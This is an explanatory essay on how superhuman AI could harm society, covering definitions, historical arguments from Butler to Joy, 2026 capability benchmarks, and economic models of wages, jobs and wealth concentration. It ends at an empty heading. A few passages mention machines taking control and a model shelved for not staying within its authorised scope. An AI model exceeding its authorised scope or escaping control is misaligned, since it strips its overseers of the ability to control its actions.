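# How Machines Far More Capable Than People Could Harm Society

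## What is a superhuman machine, and why might one cause trouble?

A superintelligence is a machine that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all intellectual work. Nobody has built one. Philosophers, computer scientists and, more recently, the heads of AI companies have argued over what such machines would do to the societies that made them. Much of the public argument is about machines turning against people, or people using them to harm each other. An older worry is that people might lose their livelihoods, their say in public affairs, their skills or their sense of purpose because machines do everything better, even if everyone involved acts sensibly and means no harm.

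### What the words mean

Most later definitions of a superhuman machine derive from one by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) called a machine "ultraintelligent" if it could far surpass any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Human intelligence would be left far behind in what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He was enthusiastic about the prospect and thought that human survival depended on building the machine early. He said it would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

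The definition alone does not imply an explosion, which also depends on how the gains change from one round of redesign to the next. Suppose each gain is r times the one before. If r is 0.5, the gains shrink and their total never exceeds twice the first gain. If r is 1 or more, the total grows without limit. Nobody knows whether r would be above or below 1 for machine design, because the easy improvements get made first, which lowers r, but a better designer finds the hard ones sooner, which raises it. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Katja Grace and colleagues (2017) asked machine-learning researchers whether the explosion argument is broadly correct. Of those who responded, 29% thought it likely or quite likely, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

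The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) made the modern term standard, applies it to any intellect that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain of interest. He describes three forms, and *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading notes on the book, gives the gist of each:

- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A simulated brain that ran a million times faster than a biological one would get through a year of thought in about half a minute.
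- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects, and suits work that divides into parallel parts. An example would be a million copies of one competent programmer, each rewriting a different piece of the same operating system.
- A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot in practice do at all. The usual comparison is with chimpanzees: no number of them, at any speed, would draft a legal code.

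The speed and collective forms require only a machine about as clever as a person, which its owner can then speed up or copy. The step from artificial general intelligence (AGI) to a superhuman machine could therefore be short. AGI here means a system that can do roughly the full range of human intellectual work at human level, though definitions vary enough to shift forecasts of its arrival by years.

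A narrow superhuman system beats all people at one task but cannot do most others. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener described a forerunner of such systems, a draughts program that, after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, could beat the man who wrote it. It was still clumsy in the endgame. Chess programs can now beat every human player, but they cannot do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

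Whether a machine is conscious makes little difference to most of the harms at issue. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, recalled overhearing a dispute about consciousness in a hotel bar in 1998. The inventor Ray Kurzweil maintained that people would become robots or merge with them, and the philosopher John Searle replied that this could not happen, because robots could not be conscious. Searle may well be right about robots, but an employer can replace a clerk with any program that does the clerk's work, and the clerk is no better off if the program feels nothing.

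### Why it matters to be needed

Most of the arguments about society start from the premise that markets, governments and cultures have served people partly because they needed human minds and hands. Firms pay wages because they need labour. Rulers who need taxpayers, soldiers and clerks have to keep them alive, fairly healthy and at least grudgingly cooperative. Songs, customs and beliefs have lasted only when people remembered them and passed them on, so those that nobody wanted died out. If a machine does everything better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed, and they lose whatever protection being needed gave them.

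Cost matters as much as ability. A machine that outperforms a surgeon at ten times the cost leaves most surgeons employed. The premise does not strictly require superintelligence, since AGI would suffice if copies were cheap enough. With superintelligence, people could also no longer check the machines' work, and would find it hard to take that work back.

The idea predates Bostrom's terms for it. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) expected people to hand all the problems of science and technology to the machines, after which nobody would need to work. He thought this would lead to utopia or extermination, depending on how the machines handled the situation, so the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. That remedy addresses a machine with the wrong aims, but not one that faithfully serves its owner when the owner no longer needs anybody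 else.

Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, described a purely economic version of the threat. In a passage that Joy reproduces, robot industries compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and drive the price of all three beyond what people can pay. Moravec suggested that governments could protect people by using taxes to support them "in high style" on the proceeds of robot labour, perhaps for a long while.

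The obvious objection is to the word "partly". Societies already feed children, pensioners and people too ill to work, and courts protect their rights, though nobody profits from their labour. Conscience, law and the vote evidently help to protect people too. A defender of the premise can answer that wage-earners pay for those protections and voters enforce them, often on behalf of their own parents, their children or themselves in old age. No large society has yet tried to maintain the protections when nobody's labour is needed. I think optimists and pessimists about a world without work disagree more about whether the protections would last than about anything to do with computers.

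### From Butler to Joy

The worry that machines could surpass people is older than the computer. In June 1863 Samuel Butler, an Englishman then living in New Zealand, published a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* in The Press of Christchurch under the name "Cellarius". He applied the theory of evolution to machinery and concluded that people were creating their own successors, and that man would in time be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

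Butler expected the machines to be kind because they would depend on people to build, feed and mend them. That protection might end once machines could reproduce by themselves, and he noted that machinery was already helping to make machinery. His letter closes by urging readers to destroy every machine, and adds that if they find this impossible, their servitude has already begun. It is hard to judge how seriously he meant it. He later put the piece into his novel *Erewhon* (1872), as Osborne notes in *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*.

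Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, had Butler's novel in mind when he wrote *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He thought that machines would soon surpass human powers and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. That same year he also warned that even if people kept the machines subservient, perhaps by cutting the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

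Wiener, unlike Butler and Turing, explained how people could lose control of a machine they can still switch off. A machine may work so fast that its operators understand what it is doing only after it has done it. An off switch then helps very little, because nobody knows in time to use it. He gave the example of a bottle factory programmed for maximum production, whose owner goes bankrupt making unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. A machine that learns to win a war game might likewise win on points while sacrificing the nation's survival, if the rules of the game do not match what the nation wants.

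Wiener advised making sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Researchers now call this the alignment problem, where alignment is the degree to which a system's goals and behaviour match what its designers or users intend. Wiener doubted that there was a clean solution. He wrote that people want a slave to be both clever and obedient, but "complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together". The bottle factory is perhaps too easy a case, since a real owner would look at the sales figures. The argument is strongest where stopping to look is a serious disadvantage, as it is for an army in the field or a trading firm with faster rivals.

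By 2000, people who ran the computer industry were considering the question too. Joy had read a partial preprint of a forthcoming book by Kurzweil and was disturbed by a passage it quoted from Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy called the crimes murderous and criminally insane, but he saw some merit in the passage's reasoning and felt he had to confront it.

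Kaczynski supposed that machines could do everything better than people, making human effort unnecessary. He argued that three futures follow, depending on who makes the decisions and what kind of people they are.

**Drift into dependence.** In this scenario, people come to depend on machines without anyone handing over power or any machine seizing it. They let machines make more of their decisions because those decisions bring better results. Meanwhile, society grows more complex, until people can no longer understand the choices that keep it running. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". The sequence is hard to interrupt because each step is reasonable on its own. However, the scenario assumes that nobody preserves a working alternative, and societies sometimes do pay for spare capacity they hope never to use.

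In one scenario, a small elite keeps control of the machines, because large systems of machines have few owners. The elite has better tools for managing everyone else than any earlier elite had, and it no longer needs their work. Kaczynski wrote that a ruthless elite might kill the majority, and that a gentler one might use propaganda or biological techniques to lower the birth rate until the majority died out. The argument depends on ownership staying concentrated and on the majority losing its political power along with its jobs, neither of which follows from the technology alone.

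**Comfort without purpose.** In this scenario, a kind elite meets everyone's physical needs, finds everyone a wholesome hobby and offers "treatment" to the dissatisfied. Kaczynski held that people need to set themselves goals and reach them by effort, which he called the "power process". He thought life without it would be so empty that the authorities would have to engineer the need away. People might then be happy, but they would have the status of domestic animals. Butler made the same comparison with his horse and dog, but his owners were machines rather than people. Kaczynski's argument depends on his claim about what people need, which many contented retired people would dispute.

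Joy tried such passages out on his friends. The computer designer Danny Hillis, responding to Kurzweil's idea of merging with robots, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. This is only partly reassuring. Gradual change gives people time to correct mistakes, but getting used to each step is also how people drift into dependence.

### Where AI stood in late 2026

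No system in October 2026 met Good's or Bostrom's definition, but measured capabilities were rising fast. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, then estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 3.5 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026). ARC-AGI-3 tests models on unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The best model scored about 0.5% when the test was released in March 2026. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard test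 set-up, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many include proofs that a computer can check line by line, but OpenAI warned that the rest could contain errors, according to *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, October 2026).

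Most of the failures involve judgement or reliability. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis and colleagues, July 2026) tested AI agents on the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Help Net Security (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* that a person still had to step in on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's own agents completed successfully. Reuters (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

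### Doubts about arrival

Sceptics can point to past predictions that failed. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1970 a journalist quoted Marvin Minsky, a leading AI researcher at MIT, as expecting a machine with the general intelligence of an average human in three to eight years.

The best-known sceptics today object to the method more than to the goal. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, calls large language models (the text-trained systems behind most current products) "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, Alliancy reported in *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026). He has long argued that a system trained to predict text does not learn how the physical world behaves, and so cannot plan well in it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has argued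 for years that such systems fail on cases unlike their training data. Expansión reported in *AGI has arrived* (September 2026) that he disputed that Astra amounts to AGI.

Recent progress weakens the claim that present methods have stalled, since scores on a test designed to be hard for them rose from 0.5% to 62.7% in half a year. LeCun's claim holds up better, because a computer can check answers in mathematics and programming but not in a great deal of other human work. The ARC-AGI-3 result can support either side. Astra scored 99.9% when the ARC Prize Foundation ran it with memory-management features that OpenAI had designed. A sceptic can reply that a truly general mind would not need those features, but an employer would simply buy them with the model. If LeCun is right, the route to superhuman machines changes, and probably the date, but the premise about human usefulness is unaffected.

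Forecasts of when AGI will arrive span decades. In July 2026, the crowd forecasts in the prediction site Metaculus's list of AGI questions were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the first general system. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, June 2026) found a median of 2050 among its experts and 2047 among superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Both medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance.

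Some of the gap comes from definitions, since the institute's requires a system better than the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Some of it may also come from forecasts that were too cautious. The institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. All of these dates are for AGI. Superintelligence would come later, and how much later depends on whether Good's intelligence explosion happens. Even 2050 is well within the working life of someone who left school in 2026.

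## Could people still earn a living?

Most people of working age live on wages, so machines that were better than people at everything would threaten their pay first. History gives reason for optimism. Over the past two centuries, machines have taken over most of the spinning, threshing, digging and arithmetic that people once did by hand, and workers in industrial countries now earn many times what their ancestors did, even after adjusting for inflation. Whether wages can keep rising as machines take over more work depends on why they rose in the past.

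### How machines raised wages

Imagine a builder who spends half of each week digging foundations and the other half laying bricks. When a mechanical digger arrives, nobody will pay for hand digging any more, a loss of work that economists call the displacement effect. But houses are now cheaper to build, so customers order more of them, and every house still needs its bricks laid. Economists call this the productivity effect. The builder can lay bricks all week and finish twice as many houses, and if enough orders come in, an hour of the builder's time earns more than before. Wages rise when the productivity effect is larger than the displacement effect.

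Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, builds both effects into a model of an economy in which AI is a separate kind of capital. In the model, better AI raises wages unless firms can replace workers with AI far more easily than standard estimates suggest. Those estimates come from machines that did part of the work and left the rest to people, as the digger helped the builder, who still had bricks to lay. If a machine can do every task as well as a person, firms can replace workers very easily, which is the case Yango treats as implausible.

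In the early 1980s the economist Wassily Leontief compared workers with horses. Tractors had first reduced the horse's role in farming and then ended it, and he expected the same to happen to people's role in production. Machines increased the demand for horses for a long time before replacing them, which makes the comparison better than it looks. Railways took over long-distance haulage in the nineteenth century, but goods and passengers still needed horses to get to and from the station. The United States had more than 21 million horses and mules in 1900, several times as many as in 1840. Lorries and tractors then took over the short trips and the ploughing, and by 1960 about 3 million horses and mules were left.

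Horses had not become any worse at pulling. The work they could still do was simply worth less than their hay and stabling.

People differ from horses in two ways that seem to matter. They can learn a new trade, which is how most displaced workers have coped so far, but that does not help if machines can do the new trade too. They can also own property and vote for redistribution, which might give them an income without a job, but this leaves open what their work would be worth.

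### What comparative advantage guarantees

Economists often answer the horse comparison with the principle of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo set out in 1817. Two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything, as long as its lead is bigger in some things than in others. Benzell and Fradkin discuss the hopeful version of this argument for AI in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* Even a machine as far beyond people in ability as people are beyond ants has opportunity costs, because while it does one job it cannot do another.

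Suppose that a machine and a person can each write reports or cook meals.

| | Reports in an hour | Meals in an hour | Reports given up to cook one meal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 100 | 20 | 5 |
| Person | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

If a person can cook two meals or write one report in an hour, a machine that is ten times better at cooking and a hundred times better at writing can produce 20 meals or 100 reports. If the person and the machine's owner trade at two reports per meal, the person can cook for an hour and exchange the two meals for four reports, instead of writing one. The owner gets two meals for four reports, instead of giving up the ten reports the machine could have written in the time it takes to cook them. Both gain at any rate between half a report and five reports per meal.

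The guarantee is only that the person will do better by trading than by not trading. The proceeds may still be too small to cover food and rent. The machine cooks two meals in six minutes, while the person takes an hour, so no employer will pay more for that hour than six minutes of machine time costs. If machine time costs $400 an hour, the person's hourly wage cannot exceed $40.

If the cost of machine time then halves every year, the cap falls to $20, $10, $5, $2.50 and, after five years, $1.25. The person cooks as well as ever and still has a comparative advantage in cooking. A legal minimum wage of $15 would not help, because from the second year onwards hiring the person would cost more than using the machine.

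The cook may be less badly off on $1.25 than it sounds. If machines also make the cook's food, clothes and furniture, and machine time is most of what those things cost, their prices fall thirty-two-fold too and the cook is no poorer. But this doesn't hold for goods that need things machines cannot multiply, chiefly land, energy and minerals. A flat, for example, needs land, so cheaper computers don't make it cheaper. Moravec's robot industries would harm people by outbidding them for these resources. The cook also loses out if machines improve faster at cooking than at making the things the cook buys.

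Scarcity can push the cap on wages back up. Suppose that after five years an hour of machine time costs $12.50 to supply, but chip factories can't keep up with orders, and a drug company will pay $300 an hour for the same machine to look for new medicines. Anyone who wants the machine to cook must outbid the drug company. The six minutes it needs to do an hour of a cook's work now cost $30, so the cook can earn up to $30 an hour instead of $1.25. People keep their jobs in this case because machine time is worth more in other work. The protection lasts as long as valuable new uses for compute (the computing power used to train or run AI systems) appear as fast as new compute does.

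### When machines can do all the work

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo, who also sits on an advisory council at Anthropic, works out where this process ends. His first premise is that AGI arrives, by which he means that a finite amount of compute can do any kind of work that people do, including physical work. His second is that the supply of compute grows without limit. He also assumes competitive markets, which pay workers and owners of compute what each adds to output, and constant returns to scale, which means that doubling every input doubles output.

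For any one task, the amount done is

X = L + Q/α

where L is hours of human work, Q is the compute devoted to the task, and α is the compute it takes to match one hour of human work. A high α means a task that is expensive to automate. Before AGI, α is infinite for many tasks, and people have to do them.

Restrepo divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Growth stalls without bottleneck work, and his examples include producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure, and science. The amount of supplementary work can stay fixed while the rest of the economy grows, without that work becoming ever more expensive. He suggests that this includes the arts, hospitality, design, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

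His first result is that machines end up doing all the bottleneck work, alongside people or instead of them. This seems to conflict with comparative advantage, under which each side specialises. But suppose that meals are a bottleneck, people do all the cooking and machines write all the reports, and the supply of compute keeps doubling. Reports pile up while the number of meals stays the same, so meals become extremely expensive, and eventually a machine owner earns more by having some machines cook. Once machines do both jobs, a meal sells for five reports, because that is what a machine gives up to cook one. People can still sell meals at that price, which is the top of the range in the example, but never for more.

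From then on an hour of human work is worth the compute it saves. In the simple case where all work is a bottleneck, total output is

Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is now all the compute in the economy, H is the compute it would take to replicate everybody's work, and A is the output that one more unit of compute yields. A worker does best in whichever job would cost a machine the most compute, and earns A times that amount. Since A settles at a level above zero, so do wages. People in supplementary jobs that machines have left alone earn less than the cost of automating them, because otherwise somebody would automate them.

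The labour share, the fraction of an economy's income paid to workers, does fall toward zero. In this case it equals H/(Q + H). When machine compute, Q, equals H, workers get half of all income, and when it is 99 times H they get 1%. Restrepo puts the world's present computing capacity at about 10^21 operations a second and uses a range of 10^15 to 10^18 for one human brain. With eight billion people, compute would have to grow between 8,000-fold and 8-million-fold for the labour share to fall to half. If it doubled every year, that would take 13 to 23 years. These numbers are very uncertain because nobody knows whether a machine needs as much computation as a brain to do the same job.

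Restrepo's most surprising result is that total wages end up higher than in an economy without AGI. He argues that workers could always set up a zone without the machines and carry on as before, so they cannot collectively earn less than they would there. This fits with the $1.25 example because he measures wages in goods, and in his model compute makes all the goods that people do not make themselves. But if the zone needs farmland and machine owners will pay more for it, the zone's members cannot carry on as before. Restrepo accepts that the argument fails if other finite resources limit output, though he expects AGI to expand the supply of land and energy too.

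In *Discussion*, a reply written for the same conference volume, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) also question the comparison because it starts from an economy with no automation. Workers today want to know what a move from partial to full automation would do. The reply points out that wages have tended to fall when machines took over the most expert part of a job. It also doubts that pay would keep matching what workers contribute if the owners of AI gained overwhelming political power.

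Some people can also lose heavily even when total wages rise. Restrepo describes two routes to the end state. If compute is scarce, firms automate tasks one at a time as compute becomes available, and wages change smoothly. If knowledge of how to automate is scarce, machines take over each task as soon as there is a breakthrough. Workers with skills that machines still lack then earn a large premium, but their pay drops suddenly once machines learn the last of those skills.

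The end state might also be a long way off. Thompson and colleagues show that the yearly gain in ordinary processor performance per dollar fell from 48% in 1994–2004 to 8% in 2008–2013, though graphics chips kept improving for longer. They also cite a 2024 analysis by Svanberg and colleagues, which found that in jobs computer vision could already do, people would remain cheaper for decades even if automation costs halved every year. This is consistent with the arithmetic above, because a task that costs $40,000 an hour to automate needs ten years of halving before the cap falls to about $40.

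### If one essential task stays human

Restrepo's conclusion depends mostly on the first premise. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) changes that premise by assuming that at least one essential physical task cannot be automated. Moravec's paradox is the observation that abstract reasoning is easy for computers while moving about and handling objects is hard, roughly the reverse of what is true for people. The paper also assumes that mental and physical work each receive a fixed share of all spending. If physical work receives half, and only people can do it, labour's share of income settles at a half and never falls further. Wages then grow along with the economy, so the people who still have such work become very rich.

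Labour keeps a share of income in the long run only if machines can never do the task, however much compute they have. In Bara's worked example, compute grows by about 22% a year, and physical work needs ten million times as much compute as mental work. Machines can do all the mental work after 11.5 years and all the physical work after about 92. Bara puts the labour share at zero by year 100. With the same numbers, Restrepo's formula gives about 17% if everybody can do physical work, but that share also falls towards zero. The ten-million-fold difference therefore delays the automation of physical work by about eighty years, which is long enough for anybody now in work and perhaps for their children.

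It is hard to argue that a physical task could never be automated. A human body does it on a few meals a day, so no law of physics forbids it, though copying the body cheaply could take a very long time. Bara's result also holds if compute stops growing before there is enough to automate the essential task, which seems more plausible than the task being impossible to automate.

Pay can rise even as the labour share, the fraction of output that goes to workers, falls. *Resolving the automation paradox* (Autor and Kausik, 2026) starts from the fact that the average wage equals output per hour multiplied by the labour share. If output is $100 an hour and workers get 60% of it, the wage is $60. If automation raises output to $150 and cuts the share to 50%, the wage rises to $75. If it then raises output to $1,000 and cuts the share to 5%, the wage falls to $50. For any given amount of capital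 per worker, there is a labour share that makes wages as high as possible, and Autor and Kausik estimate that the United States and eleven other industrial countries are all still above it. They attribute about 16% of American wage growth between 1954 and 2019 to the fall in the labour share.

They assume competition and constant returns, and that the share falls because of better technology or more capital. They expect wages to fall too if the share falls because firms gain market power. The general mechanism is more reliable than the estimates, because their formula for the wage effect contains the logarithm of capital per hour worked. Measuring capital in thousands of dollars instead of dollars could therefore change the answer, possibly reversing its sign.

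Autor and Kausik's theory is compatible with Restrepo's. With a fixed stock of capital, a labour share of zero means a wage of zero. But in Restrepo's economy, the share only approaches zero while output grows without limit. A 0.06% share of an economy a thousand times larger buys as much as 60% of the original one. Autor and Kausik do show that a falling labour share does not by itself prove that workers are getting poorer.

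### Would people pay for a human?

Some work might stay human however good the machines become, because people want a human to do it. Many people expect to go on paying for human carers, performers and priests. If they are right, such work is a better candidate for Bara's impossible task than any kind of manual work.

The case that people could still earn a living is strongest for performers. Thompson and colleagues give the example of athletes, whose struggle and achievement spectators pay to see. Chess supports this, since computers have long beaten every human player and people still follow the human champions. But one champion can entertain millions, so performing supports few full-time jobs for the size of its audience. Priests are protected if their church holds that only an ordained person can give a sacrament. A machine that gave better sermons would not meet that requirement, although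 churches do sometimes change their rules.

Most of the jobs are in care, and the case there is weaker. Restrepo asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch. He thinks enough compute can make up for the missing humanity, so α is high for such work but finite. That is surely right for diagnosis. Care workers also spend much of their day washing and lifting patients and giving medication, and many patients might prefer a machine for some of that, if only out of embarrassment. His argument is less convincing for sitting with someone who is frightened.

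If people spent even 10% of their income on work that had to be done by a person, and the economy grew a hundredfold, that 10% would be ten times today's total output. Thompson and colleagues note that people shift their spending towards healthcare, entertainment and education as they get richer, but all of that evidence comes from a time when only people could provide those services. It therefore doesn't show whether people wanted a person to provide them or only wanted the services. Pay would also depend on how many people moved into such work after losing other jobs. On present evidence, some people would probably still earn a living, but it is uncertain whether most would.

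Checking the machines' work is another job that might last. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that the cost of automating a task falls as compute becomes plentiful, while the cost of verifying the result depends on scarce human time and experience. Experienced checkers could therefore command high wages for a while, but they would lose that advantage once the machines' work became too difficult for anyone to check. New checkers would also need junior jobs to gain experience, and by 2026 economists were already debating whether AI had cut off access to those jobs.

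### Entry-level jobs in 2026

The best-known evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, an August 2026 update of a 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen followed a fixed set of American firms with between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. They sorted occupations into fifths by how exposed their tasks are to language models. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group was 19% smaller than it would have been if it had grown as fast as the rest. This gap was 15% in July 2025.

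Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment at these firms grew by about 6%. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs, but those already in such jobs did not leave or lose them at a higher rate than before. Employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do a task outright, and was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help them do the task.

The authors call their findings descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the gap. They also compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, allowing for other differences between them. For workers aged 22 to 25, the gaps in employment growth were as follows.

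| Differences allowed for | Gap (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| None | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Working from home | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, and education explains about half. With controls for all three factors, the remaining gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Education may matter because something other than AI hurt graduates, who happen to work in exposed jobs. Or AI may be good at the book knowledge that a degree certifies, in which case controlling for education removes part of AI's effect. A similar gap appears in jobs that need no degree, which counts somewhat against the first explanation. But the gap is larger in the ADP sample than in national surveys, and exposed and unexposed occupations were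 already following different trends before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. Both findings count against AI as the cause.

The main rival explanation is remote work, which makes juniors harder to supervise and slows their learning, so firms whose staff work from home have less reason to hire them. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) tested both AI and remote work as explanations, using 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia from 2017 to 2025. The same occupations tend to be exposed to both, with a rank correlation of 0.77. When each is tested separately, a large difference in exposure (two standard deviations) predicts a fall of about five percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When they are tested together, the remote-work effect remains, but the AI effect shrinks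 sharply and is often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that actually advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

Other findings also cast doubt on whether AI is to blame for young people's trouble finding work. The economist Joshua Mask found lower earnings among new workers in occupations suited to remote work but no consistent harm from exposure to AI, according to Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work, not AI, may be hurting young job seekers* (2026). David Deming, a Harvard economist, notes in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder to get a job* (2026) that junior hiring began to fall about six months before ChatGPT came out. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* reports that unemployment has also risen over three years among young people without degrees, who are much less likely to work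 in jobs exposed to AI. Employ America's *Don't blame AI for the rise in recent graduate unemployment* cites a census survey in which only 3.7% of American firms reported using AI in September 2023.

The timing is evidence against AI having started the decline, but it is weaker evidence about the years since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the position of exposed young workers had returned to roughly its pre-pandemic level by November 2022 and has worsened ever since, well into 2026. When they allowed for remote work, using Lambert and Schindler's own measure, their gap narrowed only from 17.9 points to 15.2. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count young people in jobs, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires, using data that end in 2025. Because exposure to AI and exposure to remote work are so closely correlated, small differences in method can change which one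 appears to explain the decline. Lambert and Schindler do not rule out large effects of AI on the labour market.

Both explanations may be partly right. Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* argues that working from home broke junior office jobs into separate, written-down tasks of the sort a language model can take over. The evidence so far supports a real decline in openings for young people in exposed occupations, but does not show a general loss of jobs. AI is plausibly part of the cause of that decline.

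### Why these data cannot settle the matter

If AI did cause the whole 19% gap, firms were using machines to do junior employees' work and keeping experienced staff, whom the machines made more productive. The builder's story has the same pattern. This pattern has turned out well for workers as a group many times before, though often badly for the people whose work machines took over first.

If AI instead caused none of it, we could infer little about the effects of machines that can also do the experienced workers' jobs. In Restrepo's model, people with the last skills that machines lack earn unusually high wages right up until machines acquire those skills, so both an optimist and a pessimist would expect senior staff to be well paid in 2026.

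The economic models also differ on whether any valuable task will stay out of the machines' reach, whether compute will become cheap faster than land and energy do, and how much people will pay for a person when a machine would do. Payroll records from firms using the AI systems of 2026 provide almost no evidence on these questions. Trends in such records may also not continue. In 1900, the number of horses in the United States had been growing for sixty years, but it later fell sharply as cars and tractors replaced them.

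## Who would own the gains and hold power?

In Restrepo's model of an economy with AGI, wages stay above zero, but workers' share of total income falls towards zero and the rest goes to the people who own the machines. A household's standard of living would then depend mostly on what it owned, and about a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own.

### An economy of owners

That figure comes from *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), an essay by the Stanford economist Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcast host who often interviews AI researchers. The essay revives the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich save more than the poor and get better returns, so inequality keeps growing until a war, a tax or a spendthrift heir interrupts it.

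Piketty argued that wealth tends to concentrate among those who own capital. Trammell and Patel, like most economists, think he was wrong about the past. Machines have needed people to work them, so as owners accumulated more machines, fewer workers were available for each new one. Returns fell and wages rose, which limited inequality. Machines that need no workers would remove this limit, and Piketty's account would then become true.

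Suppose two households each own $1 million of capital in an economy where wages hardly matter and capital returns 10% a year. One household saves 80% of its income and the other saves 20%. Each household's capital grows at its saving rate times the return, so the first household's capital grows 8% a year and the second's grows 2%.

| Year | Savers' capital | Spenders' capital | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
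| 0 | $1.00m | $1.00m | 1.0 |
| 10 | $2.16m | $1.22m | 1.8 |
| 20 | $4.66m | $1.49m | 3.1 |
| 30 | $10.06m | $1.81m | 5.6 |

In the first year, the savers spend $20,000 and the spenders spend $80,000. By year 30, the savers are richer and also spend more, at about $201,000 a year compared with about $145,000 for the spenders.

Suppose the spenders' only daughter inherits everything in year 30 and decides to catch up. If she also saves 80%, the gap stays at 5.6 to one permanently. If she saves every dollar, her capital grows at 10% a year while the other family's grows at 8%, and she catches up after about 93 years. Today she could also try to earn more by training as a surgeon or starting a company. In an economy of owners, machines would be better surgeons, and they would also start the companies, on behalf of whoever had paid for them. A gifted athlete might still rise, for the reasons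 that protect performers' pay, but most talents would earn little.

The example makes the future look more equal than it is likely to be, because both households start with the same wealth. Among American households, the richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares and the poorer half own 1%. Much of the poorer half's wealth is housing, and Trammell and Patel doubt that automation would add much to the value of an ordinary house. Large investors can also buy into private companies that are closed to small investors, and such companies' share of American corporate capital has grown from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If the savers in the example earned 12% a year instead of 10% because of their greater wealth, they would have $15.6 million after 30 years.

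Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same income and 1 if one person has it all. Trammell and Patel suggest that income inequality could reach about 0.95 even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same return. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014.

Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years they have grown faster on average, because they had plenty of workers who became far more productive with modern equipment. If equipment can run without workers, each country's income would depend on the capital it already has. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources account for only about 5% of world income.

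### What the economists dispute

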